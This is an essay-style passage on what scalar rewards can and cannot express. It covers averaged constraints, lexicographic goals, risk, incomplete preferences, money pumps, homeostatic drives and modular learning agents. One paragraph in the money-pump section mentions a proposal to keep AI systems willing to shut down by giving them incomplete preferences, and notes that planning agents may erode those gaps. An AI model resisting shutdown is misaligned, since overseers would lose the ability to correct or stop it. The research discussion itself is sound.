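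The guarantee fails for policies that randomise. An agent that tosses a coin at every meal eats one meat meal a day on average, so it satisfies both limits, yet on half of all days it eats the same thing twice. Miura's condition for the general case is that no unacceptable policy may take each action in each state exactly as often as a mixture of acceptable policies does. The coin-tossing agent violates this condition. Limits on averages cannot rule it out, so for this goal it is better to have the agent remember what it ate for lunch.

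### Strict priorities

Under a *lexicographic* goal, one objective has strict priority and the next matters only in a tie, as in alphabetical order. Suppose the translator always puts work first. A weight of 3 on work and 1 on friends gives A 30, B 16 and C 10, which is the right order. Any weight on work above 2.5 gives this order, because the smallest difference in work is 4 and the largest difference in friends is 10. For any finite list of options, a large enough weight on the more important objective makes even its smallest nonzero gap outweigh everything else.

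If the translator can randomise, there is no smallest gap between work scores. Suppose policy P chooses A 1% of the time and B otherwise, averaging (4.06, 3.96), while policy Q chooses A 40% of the time and C otherwise, averaging (4, 6). Strict priority ranks P first because it scores 0.06 more for work, but a weighted sum agrees only if the weight on work is above 34. If P chooses A only 0.1% of the time, the weight must be above 334, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward reproduces a lexicographic ranking unless the objectives are trivial, equivalent or exact opposites.

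In this example a large weight still selects the best policy, A, even though it ranks some of the others wrongly. When the choice is continuous, a large weight can fail to select the best policy as well. Suppose that delivering a translation x hours late harms the client by x² and benefits the translator by x, because she has more time with her friends. If the client has strict priority, she should deliver on time. With a weight of W on the client, she maximises x − Wx², which makes her 1/(2W) hours late. The delay is three minutes for a weight of 10 and 1.8 seconds for a weight of 1,000, and no finite weight makes it zero.

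A scalar cannot represent a full lexicographic ordering, as Vamplew and colleagues write. But an engineer who only needs the best of a finite list of policies can use a scalar that puts a large weight on the higher-priority objective.

### Risk and unused options

A cautious person may prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution with a utility that grows more slowly as the total reward rises, such as its square root. With the square root, the certain 5 has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble averages about 1.66.

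Skalse and Abate proved that changing the reward at each step cannot make an ordinary reward risk-averse when the discount is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank every possible history in the same order, their returns can differ only in zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The standard formulas for risk aversion all change returns in more than these two ways.

A cautious agent's choice depends on what it already has. If the translator has already earned 100, the square root of her total averages 10.27 with the gamble and 10.25 without it, so she should gamble. A reward that ignores her earnings is the same whether or not she has already earned the 100, so it cannot produce both choices. If the state includes her total so far, the reward can be the change in its square root. This kind of caution therefore violates only the fifth axiom, and adding memory to the state is enough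 to let a reward express it.

A goal that penalises variance breaks independence, and giving the agent more memory does not change that. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and can then choose to receive 0 or 1. If the penalty for variance is large, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. They trace the problem to the fifth axiom and fix it with a larger state, which lets the agent remember the first reward. This produces the right policy in their example, but the goal still breaks independence. Suppose an agent scores each policy by its average minus three times its variance. It prefers a certain 2 to a certain 0. A coin toss between 2 and 0 has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −2, which is worse than a certain 0. Mixing each option half-and-half with a certain 0 has reversed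 the agent's preference, which independence does not allow.

Skalse and Abate also identify *modal* goals, which concern what remains possible, such as the instruction that a robot should always be able to return to its starting point. A robot that complies may still never go back, so a record of its movements doesn't show whether it complied. In a known environment, a designer can penalise the places with no way back, but those places differ between environments, so no single reward expresses the instruction in every environment. The wish that Bob would refuse to bet in a casino is different because it concerns what he would do, not what his surroundings allow.

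### Objectives with different discounts

The translator's appetite and ambition needed different discounts, and ignoring such a difference can lead to bad choices. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Silviu Pitis gives the example of a procrastinator who can work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work gives 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. Over endless days, playing forever is worth 1 and working forever is worth 3. Playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2, which is the best plan of all. But the same calculation gives the same result tomorrow and every day after, so the procrastinator keeps putting off work and ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

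Pitis proves that no other formula would avoid this problem, given some technical conditions and three assumptions about the combined preferences. They must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, rank two options equally whenever every objective does, and stay consistent over time, so that today's preferences about tomorrow's options still hold tomorrow. The combined discount must then equal every objective's own discount, which is impossible if the objectives' discounts differ.

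The solution is to multiply the weight of each objective by its own discount after every step. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the procrastinator works. The state needs only one extra number for each objective, but this method commits the agent to the preferences it had on the first day. Pitis thinks later preferences should count too and proposes letting the old ones fade gradually.

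### Weighted combinations and the charge of irrationality

Silver's group and Vamplew's disagree partly about how much of the past a scalar reward may depend on. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) say they think a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley take "weighted combinations" to mean a linear weighted sum, which cannot select B. They also report that Sutton told them after a talk they gave in 2015 that there was "no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

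The formal setup in *Reward is enough* allows more than a weighted sum, though that is the natural reading. The environment issues the reward and may depend on the whole history, so the reward can use running totals. A scalar reward can then express a preference for B, caution about the total, and a combination of objectives with different discounts. Skalse and Abate's theorems don't contradict this, because they apply only to rewards that depend on just the current state and action. Allowing memory also weakens one of Vamplew and colleagues' arguments, that pain and hunger cannot share a reward because one is urgent and the other can wait for hours. Pitis's result implies that different time scales require extra memory, which is a much smaller demand than a separate reward for each.

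Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger case about goals that involve averages. They propose giving the agent a vector reward and a utility function that describes what its user wants. The agent still reduces everything to one number before it acts, but it can average each objective first. It can therefore maximise either average utility or the utility of the average, while an agent given a ready-made scalar reward can maximise only average utility. They also argue that vectors are more general, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. That is true, but *Reward is enough* is about whether a scalar suffices, and greater generality alone does not answer that question.

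Several of the goals above are not irrational, so a defender of scalar rewards cannot exclude them from a theory of goals on the grounds that they break the axioms of rational choice. Choosing B for the sake of the worse objective satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so does square-root caution. Pitis's procrastinator has two objectives, each of which also satisfies the fifth axiom. All of these goals need memory, but that does not make them irrational.

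Lexicographic goals violate continuity because they rank one value strictly above another. Someone who ranks work strictly above friends, for example, would accept no risk to work, however small, for any gain with friends. But most people who say that a promise comes first probably mean that it has a very large weight, which a scalar reward can represent.

The charge is most serious for constraints on averages, because they break independence. Suppose the translator's 60/40 lottery comes out in favour of her friends. She wants to work as much as possible, so she may be tempted to draw again, and it is hard to explain why a day of work that didn't happen should stop her. If she wants a balance over time, she doesn't need a lottery. The reward for ten Saturdays can be her total for work if her total for friends is at least 40, and 0 otherwise. The best plan is then six days of work and four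 with friends, and this goal obeys independence once ten Saturdays count as one history. Many limits people set themselves, such as seeing friends twice a month, look more like limits on totals than limits on probabilities.

Some goals do concern the chances themselves, though. A parent with one concert ticket and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the ticket to either child outright, and few people would call that irrational. Pitis doubts that preferences over histories have to satisfy the independence axiom, since people often judge what happened by what might have happened instead. A defender of the axiom can answer that a ticket won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a ticket handed over without one. If the history records the toss, a scalar reward can include a bonus for fairness. But if anyone may redescribe the outcomes whenever a preference seems to violate independence,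 the axiom rules out almost no preferences. The designer also has to know in advance which features of a history people will care about.

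## Can conflicting human values be placed on one scale?

Someone with a strict priority, or with a limit on an average, can still rank any two options, even though no single reward reproduces the whole ranking. Some philosophers think people often have no ranking when their values conflict. If so, the completeness axiom fails, and adding memory to the state won't fix this, because there is no complete ranking for a reward to match.

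### Values without a common unit

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted human motives into ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. His surveys ask people how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives, and most people can answer. But a translator who rates benevolence slightly above achievement can't work out from those ratings whether to give this Saturday to a friend or to a deadline.

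"Irreducible" can mean several things, which *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) distinguishes. Vamplew and colleagues therefore move too quickly when they describe people's psychological objectives as irreducible and treat this as evidence against scalar rewards. Beauty is irreducible to pleasure if there is more to being beautiful than giving pleasure. Two values are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both, so that nobody can call fairness 20 units more valuable than pleasure. Two options are *incomparable* if they cannot be ranked at all in the respect that matters. Values can be incommensurable while the options remain comparable, because a list of priorities ranks its items without measuring the distances between them.

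A scalar reward requires only the ranking, provided that the ranking includes gambles. If the translator can rank every gamble involving friendship and work, and her rankings satisfy the other axioms, one scale can represent her preferences about both. The scale need not measure anything that friendship and work have in common.

### A slightly better career

The best-known argument that some options cannot be ranked starts from an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells. A person can become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist, and neither career seems better. Suppose law scores A = (6, 3) on (security, self-expression) and music scores B = (3, 6). Let A+ = (6.5, 3) be the same legal career with a slightly higher salary.

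Suppose neither a career in law nor a career in music is better than the other. If the two were equally good, a small rise in salary for one would make it better than the other. But a small rise doesn't seem to settle the choice, so the two careers are not equally good. None of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) therefore holds between them. Chang calls this the *small-improvement argument*.

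No scoring formula can reproduce these judgements. With a weight of w on security and 1 − w on self-expression, A and B tie only at w = 0.5, where both score 4.5. A+ then scores 4.75, more than B. A more complicated formula has the same problem, because if it scores A and B equally and A+ above A, it must also score A+ above B.

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) sorts the usual responses to such cases into three groups. Some philosophers think that either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, but people cannot tell which. Others think the careers are incomparable. A third group, which includes John Broome, thinks "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so it is neither true nor false that law is the better career. Someone could also resist the argument by rejecting transitivity, which it relies on, but few people would prefer that response.

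Chang proposes that the careers are *on a par*, a fourth way of being comparable. Her argument can be adapted to these numbers. If the lawyer's security is lowered from 6 to 3 in half-point steps, the last career, (3, 3), is clearly worse than B, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect cannot turn comparable options into incomparable ones. If so, (3.5, 3) is also comparable with B, and so is each career up to and including A. One objection is that the same style of reasoning would prove that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap of sand. Chang acknowledges the resemblance and argues separately that these career comparisons are not borderline cases.

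Ignorance would be the easiest explanation for a reward designer to handle, because there would be a correct ranking to discover. But it is hard to believe that someone who knows both careers well is undecided only because they don't know which is better. Parity still violates the completeness axiom, which allows only better, worse and equal. However, parity can justify choosing either career, which Chang thinks incomparability would rule out.

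### Preferences with gaps

Economists have worked out what utility theory looks like when some options are unranked. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed the first such theory. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, later proved that preferences with gaps correspond to a set of utility functions, U, in place of a single one. For any two lotteries p and q,

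p ≿ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

where E_p(u) is the average utility of p according to u. One option is preferred only if every utility function in the set agrees. The theorem needs transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, and it covers any finite set of outcomes.

Suppose the person choosing a career considers any weight on security between 0.4 and 0.6 reasonable:

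| Weight on security | A (6, 3) | A+ (6.5, 3) | B (3, 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

A+ ranks above A at every weight, but whether either ranks above B depends on the weight. No single formula could produce this pattern. But once the legal career improves enough to score more than 7.5 for security, it ranks above B at every weight in the range.

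The rule can also rank gambles whose outcomes it cannot rank. The philosopher Caspar Hare imagined a choice similar to this one. Let B+ = (3, 6.5) be a slightly better musical career than B. The first gamble gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails, and the second gives B on heads and A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the first gamble's outcome is not better than the second's. But the first gamble averages (4.75, 4.75) and the second (4.5, 4.5), so the first scores higher under every weight. Hare also thinks a person should take the first gamble.

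In this model, however, a small improvement to one option can turn a comparable pair into an unranked one, which Chang's principle rules out. B ranks above a legal career of (5, 3) because it is better at every weight below 0.6 and ties at 0.6. Raising the legal career's security by half a point, to (5.5, 3), leaves the pair unranked because some weights then favor the legal career and others favor B. Chang thinks that orderings with gaps leave out some of the attitudes people can have towards their options.

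Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already seen that dropping completeness might lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", as Dubra and colleagues point out. If each utility function in the set also obeys the fifth axiom, each has its own Markov reward, and these rewards together form a vector. An agent that receives this vector can rule out any policy that is worse than another according to every utility function in the set.

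### What people do when values conflict

Hesitation alone is weak evidence that an agent lacks a ranking of its options. In the 1940s the psychologist Neal Miller studied rats that had learned to run down an alley to food and then received electric shocks there. They typically ran part of the way and stopped. Miller proposed that the pull of the food and the fear of the shock both grow as the rat gets closer, but the fear grows faster. Suppose that x feet from the food the pull is 6 − 0.5x and the fear is 10 − 1.5x. They are equal at four feet, so the rat approaches when it is further away and retreats when it is closer. A rat that maximized a single score peaking at four feet would stop in the same place.

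The results of a shopping experiment are harder to fit to a single score. In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) asked students to imagine a one-day sale. When the shop offered a Sony CD player for $99, well below its list price, 66% said they would buy it and 34% would wait. When it also offered a better Aiwa player for $169, 27% chose each player and 46% would wait. If every option had a fixed value, adding a second bargain could not have made more students wait, because anyone who preferred the Sony to waiting could still buy it.

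Two bargains might lead a shopper to expect more, which would make waiting more attractive. When the second player was instead an inferior Aiwa at its regular price, only 24% would wait and 73% chose the Sony. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) proposes that people look for reasons to resolve a conflict and justify their choice. On this account, shoppers can justify buying the Sony because it is better than the inferior Aiwa, but they lose that reason when the alternative is the better Aiwa. Later experiments have not established a robust link between conflict and putting off a choice, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

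Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for people whose preferences form a cycle. He used five gambles, labelled a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later gamble lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The students saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so the difference in chance between neighbouring gambles was easy to ignore. Tversky expected some students to choose by prize when two gambles were neighbours and by chance when they were far apart.

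Eight of 18 Harvard students showed this pattern in a first session. Tversky invited them back because they seemed likely to show it again, and they made each choice 20 times over five weekly sessions. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 80%, c over d 95% and d over e every time, but also chose e over a 75% of the time. Six of the eight made circular choices of some kind, and the result was statistically significant for five. Of 36 people in a separate group, 13 showed the pattern in a single session, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the differences between the chances.

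In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider Tversky's data and argue that there is still no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences. One difficulty is that when a person's ranking changes from day to day, her choices can form a circle overall even if her preferences are never circular. Suppose the translator's order is noodles, soup, sandwich on a third of days, soup, sandwich, noodles on another third, and sandwich, noodles, soup on the rest. Over time she chooses noodles over soup, soup over the sandwich, and the sandwich over noodles, each two-thirds of the time.

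Changing rankings cannot explain every set of numbers, though. The student's choices went against the order a, b, c, d, e in 25%, 20%, 5% and 0% of trials at the four steps. These total 50%, so even if the ranking changed from trial to trial, a would rank above e at least half the time. The student chose a in only 5 of 20 trials. Each figure comes from 20 choices, so chance may account for some of the gap.

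People also refuse to make some comparisons. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick child and keeping a million dollars for the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the child. When the choice was between two sick children, they thought better of him if he took a long time.

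Raz makes a similar point about being offered money to leave one's spouse for a month. He argues that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. Chang replies that incomparability is symmetric, whereas people who would never sell a friendship might gladly pay for one. That suggests they rank friendship far above money, at least up to some very large sum. Tetlock's participants also seem to have a firm ranking, because they approved of an administrator who quickly chose the child. People can therefore refuse to bargain and still rank the options firmly, and a scalar reward could represent that ranking.

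### Whether choices reveal a ranking

People must act, but they can choose between two careers without ranking them. Many economists infer preferences from choices, and on this view the person who becomes a lawyer has ranked law at least as high as music. The economist Amartya Sen, however, distinguished choosing an option at least as good as every other from choosing one that is merely not worse than any other. If the two careers are unranked, the second standard permits either.

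A series of choices can show which standard a person used in a way that a single choice cannot. Suppose someone always takes A+, an improved version of A, over A, but sometimes takes A over B and sometimes B over A+. They are not indifferent between A and B, because then they would always take A+ over B. Either their values don't rank A against B, or they made a mistake or changed their mind.

A designer who wants only an acceptable choice may not need to represent the gap. Dubra and colleagues prove that, under their axioms, a single utility function can respect every preference the person does have. A weight of 0.5 does this for the three careers. But the function also ranks options that the person did not, always putting A+ above B, and nobody could tell from the function alone which rankings came from the person.

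Bowling and colleagues reply to Kahneman and Tversky's experiments that inconsistent behavior does not make a goal inconsistent. This reply also works well for Tversky's gambles. His participants were almost certain that their choices had been transitive, so they would probably see circular choices as a mistake. The reply works less well for the two careers, because a person can think carefully, make no mistake and still find that neither career is better.

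### Exploitation and the cost of memory

Other defenders of completeness argue that gaps in an agent's preferences let others exploit it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory this way. The simplest case is circular preferences. If Tversky's student really preferred a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e and e to a, the student would swap a for e, e for d, d for c and c for b, then pay a small fee to get a back, ending up with the original gamble and less money.

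An agent with a gap in its ranking can lose in a similar way. Suppose the person starts with A+ and can swap it for B. Neither is better, so she may accept. She may then swap B for A for the same reason, which leaves her with (6, 3) instead of the (6.5, 3) she started with. Unlike the student, she doesn't prefer any of these swaps, so she may lose but doesn't have to.

*There are no coherence theorems* objects that money-pump arguments, unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. In this case, someone who trades A+ for B loses only if her earlier choices don't influence her next one. Broome suggests that choosing music over law is also choosing it over any worse legal career. By the same reasoning, she should refuse to trade B for A, because A is worse than the A+ she already turned down. She then never ends up with A after holding A+.

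She can also prevent this loss without memory, by accepting only swaps for something strictly better. But this rule can miss an improvement, as the discussion in *Why Not Subagents* shows. If she starts with A and can reach A+ only through B, she refuses to swap A for B and keeps A. To avoid both problems, she has to look ahead as well as remember. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* derives conditions under which an agent with gaps in its preferences avoids any sequence of actions that foreseeably leaves it worse off.

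One drawback is that whether she may trade B for A now depends on how she got B. If she started with B, she may accept A, but if she gave up A+ for B, she must refuse. Her state therefore has to include the options she has turned down. With 20 possible careers, there are about a million possible sets of rejected options, although she could ignore many of them in practice.

The rule also needs a justification. Gustafsson argues against *resolute choice*, which means sticking to a plan even when one's present preferences no longer support it. A+ is no longer available and nothing about A or B has changed, so it is hard to see why the loss of A+ should rule out the swap. Broome allows her to disown the earlier choice and take A. He thinks she is then worse off than she could have been but not irrational, so he in effect accepts some exploitation.

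Remembering past choices protects the gaps in her preferences, but it also narrows them. After giving up A+ for B, she refuses A just as she would if she ranked B above A. This matters for Elliott Thornley's proposal to keep AI systems willing to shut down by giving them incomplete preferences, because the proposal relies on the gaps lasting. A critic commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* suspects that an agent that plans ahead does all of this narrowing at the first step.

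Even so, she does not become an ordinary utility maximiser. Suppose she gives up A+ for B on one occasion, and on another starts with B and swaps it for A. A utility maximiser would make the first swap only if she valued B at least as highly as A+, and therefore more than A. She would make the second only if she valued A at least as highly as B. No fixed utility for the three careers fits both choices, although a utility that also depended on the options she had turned down could.

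## Should many needs share one reward or each have its own value function?

Hunger and thirst conflict in a simpler way than careers in law and music, because the body has target levels for food, water and temperature, and an agent can measure how far it is from each target. The agent can merge those distances into a single reward, or it can keep a separate reward and value function for each need and combine them only when it chooses an action.

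### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, take the first approach. Homeostasis is the body's upkeep of a stable internal state. They describe that state as a list of levels, H = (h₁, h₂, …), and the ideal state as a list of set points, H*. The *drive* is the distance between the two:

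D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

When the exponents n and m are both 2, this is the ordinary straight-line distance, also known as Euclidean distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

The psychologist Clark Hull had already explained motivation as the reduction of drives, and his theory dominated the field in the 1940s and 1950s. It could not explain why people value money, which does not reduce any drive by itself. Keramati and Gutkin feed the reward to a learning agent with a value function, so anything that predicts food or water can become valuable.

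Suppose the translator's set points for food and water are (5, 5) and the drive is the straight-line distance. The table shows what the same meal and the same drink are worth to her on two different evenings:

| Levels (food, water) | Drive | Two units of food | Two units of water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 4) | 4.12 | +1.89 | 0 |
| (4.5, 1) | 4.03 | −0.24 | +1.97 |

On the first evening, the meal takes her from (1, 4) to (3, 4), and her drive falls from 4.12 to 2.24. On the second, the meal takes her food level from half a unit too low to one and a half units too high, so her drive rises slightly. Her priorities therefore reverse even though the formula and its weights stay the same.

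This works only if the agent can observe its internal levels. If it sees only the plate and the two evenings are equally common, it learns that the plate is worth about 0.82, which is wrong on both evenings.

The needs also affect each other. Two units of food are worth 2 at (1, 5), where only food is low, but about 1.18 at (1, 1), where the translator is also very thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in animals, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behavior. If the exponents are changed to n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortfall. Because squaring gives large shortfalls more weight, someone two units short of food gains 4 − 1 = 3 from one certain unit but only 2 on average from a coin toss between two units and none, so she avoids the gamble.

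### Why the agent has to discount

Adding up the discounted rewards gives

return = D(H₀) − (1 − γ)[D(H₁) + γD(H₂) + γ²D(H₃) + …]

The starting drive D(H₀) is fixed, so the policy with the highest return also has the lowest discounted total of drive. Keramati and Gutkin prove this equivalence for any discount factor below 1. It gives a reason to maximise reward, because doing so keeps the body stable.

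Without discounting, the equivalence fails. If one agent's drive goes from 4 to 2 to 0 and another's goes from 4 to 8 to 0, both earn a total reward of 4, because the second agent regains on the way down what it lost in the rise to 8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first path earns 3.8 and the second 3.2, so an agent that maximizes discounted reward avoids the dangerous detour.

However, moving away from a set point is sometimes worthwhile. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its set point but helps the immune system return to normal. An agent that minimises total drive over time can accept the fever, but one that always chooses the largest immediate reduction in drive would not.

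The agent can also act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learned the same response. Warming up at the cue causes a small deviation from normal but prevents a larger one later.

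An old objection to drive theories is that food injected into a vein reduces the drive but does not act as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much an outcome will reduce the drive, without waiting for digestion. Injected food has no taste, so its estimated value is zero. The same mechanism could explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories. The reply is plausible, but it means that stability is guaranteed only if the estimates are right on average. An agent that overestimates the benefits of sweet things can collect a lot of reward and still go hungry.

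### Limits that an agent cannot trade away

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon object to merging needs into one reward because an organism dies if a bodily variable passes certain limits. A drive is therefore more like a minimum requirement than a quantity to trade against others.

The straight-line distance does rank some states wrongly near such a limit. Suppose a water level below 1 is fatal. At (5, 0.5) the translator has enough food but dies of thirst, and her drive is 4.5. At (1.5, 1.5) she is hungry and thirsty but alive, and her drive is 4.95, so the formula ranks this state below death. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drives are 20.25 and about 17.3, which is the right order. But the formula still ranks a fatal (5, 0.9) above a survivable (1.4, 1.4), because these exponents penalize large deviations heavily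 but don't specify the water level at which she dies.

A designer can mark the limit directly by ending the episode with a large penalty when water falls below 1. The reward is still a scalar, so it obeys the continuity axiom, and the agent will accept a small enough risk of death for a large enough gain.

Hamidi and Deacon describe a stricter requirement, in which an animal gathers food while keeping its average risk within a "survival budget". No scalar reward can express this constraint on an average. But lethal limits alone don't show that animals have such goals. An animal could instead weigh the risk of death against the benefit of food, and take more risk when it is closer to starving. A fixed budget could even make survival less likely, since a starving animal may die if it stays in its burrow.

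Keramati and Gutkin tested whether an agent that starts with no knowledge of its needs would reach extreme states while learning. The agent started 30 units from its set point and could raise or lower its internal level by one unit at a time. A long run of steps in the wrong direction is unlikely, and each step that raises the drive makes the agent less likely to repeat it. In a million trials, one agent never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that each had 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61. Most agents therefore stayed well away from extremes, but at least one would have died if a deviation of 60 had been fatal.

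Hamidi and Deacon note that homeostatic theories, including Keramati and Gutkin's and a related one by Juechems and Summerfield, leave the origin of the set points to evolution. For an artificial agent, a designer has to choose the set points and exponents. Those choices determine how much thirst is as bad as a given amount of hunger, so using the formula still requires deciding how the objectives trade off.

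### One learner for each need

Hamidi and Deacon also cite experiments in which agents made of several competing "selves" outperformed agents with a single combined reward. The first, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022), used a small grid world with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner. The agent started in the centre and could see only the nine squares around it and its own four internal levels. These levels started at 0.5, had set points of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. Each agent had one continuous run of 30,000 steps.

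The researchers compared two designs, both based on the deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The *monolithic* agent had one large network, and its reward was the fall in the combined drive. The *modular* agent had four smaller networks, one for each resource, and each network's reward was the fall in the drive for its own resource. To choose a move, the modular agent added the four networks' values for each direction and usually took the direction with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million trainable parameters in total, so the modular agent did not have more capacity. The researchers used a discount of 0.5 for both agents because it worked best for the monolithic one.

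Dulberg and colleagues first compared how the agents explore. Such agents usually make many random moves early on to avoid settling on a poor policy before seeing the alternatives. The researchers varied the length of this phase from 1 step to 10,000. The monolithic agent improved as the phase got longer. The modular agent did about equally well at every length, and with almost no random moves it matched or beat the best monolithic agents. This is probably because each network can lead the agent to places that the other networks then learn about. For example, when the water network's values are high enough to send the agent to the water, the other three networks learn about a corner that their own values would not have led it to.

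The modular agent also learned to hold its levels steady sooner than the monolithic agent, which overshot the set points before settling.

At step 15,000 the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three levels stable, while the monolithic agent's were disrupted and showed no clear recovery. All of the modular agent's networks also received the unfamiliar value, so the difference was not simply due to three of them lacking access to it.

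However, the two designs had different rewards. Dulberg and colleagues used n = 4 and m = 2, so each module's drive was the square of its deviation, and the four modules' rewards together measured the fall in the sum of squares. The monolithic agent's drive was the square root of the sum of fourth powers. The difference matters most when one level is stuck at 20, which is 15 above its set point. Suppose another level improves from two units short to one, and the remaining levels are at their set points. The module for the improving level still gets a reward of 3. If the stuck level stays in the combined drive, as the published formula implies, the monolithic agent's reward falls from 3 to about 0.03. The monolithic agent's trouble may therefore come largely from the formula. A fairer test would also include a single network trained on the sum of the four modules' rewards.

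Such a network would have a scalar reward, so we can learn little from this experiment about what one reward can express. For any fixed policy, the sum of the four value functions is the value function of the summed reward. An agent that adds up its modules' values therefore pursues a goal that a single reward can represent. Keeping the modules separate could help it learn that goal, but it could pursue a different kind of goal only by combining the values in another way, such as by always favoring the need with the worst prospects.

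A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested modular agents in more environments. They again explored without being forced to, coped better with change, and kept their levels stable as the number of needs grew. The researchers attribute the last two advantages to this exploration and to more efficient internal representations. The additional tests make it less likely that the original result depended on one grid, but the needs in the original study were unusually easy to separate. Each resource affected only one level and never ran out, and every need had the same set point. Human needs such as hunger and body temperature, or work and friendship, are not independent in this way.

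### When separate plans do not add up

Dulberg and colleagues' agent follows a design called *Q-decomposition*, which Russell and Zimdars analysed in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). Each module has its own reward and estimates a value for every possible action. A central arbitrator then adds up the modules' values for each action and selects the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars found that whether this leads to the best overall policy depends on how the modules learn.

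A module can learn by Q-learning or Sarsa. Both move the value of an action towards the next reward plus the discounted value of the next action. Q-learning uses the next action that the module rates highest, while Sarsa uses the one that the agent actually takes. Q-learning therefore assumes that the agent will follow the module's best plan. That assumption is safe for a single learner, but when there are several modules, the arbitrator may choose a different action.

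Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show what can go wrong. In a version of their example, the translator stands between a restaurant and a water fountain. She can go to either, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or wait where she is for a reward of 0. The discount is 0.9. If each module uses Q-learning, they arrive at these values:

| Action | Food module | Water module | Sum |
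| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the restaurant | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go to the fountain | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The food module's value for waiting is 9, based on her eating at the next step. The water module's value is based on her drinking at that step. She can't do both, but the sum counts both, so she waits. The values are the same at the next step, so she waits forever.

Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot choose between equally good options. A coin toss would save the donkey but wouldn't help the translator, because waiting has a strictly higher score than either the restaurant or the fountain.

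Sarsa corrects this mistake. As long as she keeps waiting, each module learns that waiting leads only to more waiting, and each full update multiplies its value for waiting by 0.9. After six updates the sum has fallen from 18 to about 9.6, so she goes to the restaurant or the fountain. Laroche and colleagues prove that if every module sees the complete state and learns from the arbitrator's best action, the modules' updates add up to the update a single Q-learner would make on the summed reward. For agents that store their values in a table, this version of the modular design therefore learns the same thing at the same speed as the monolithic one.

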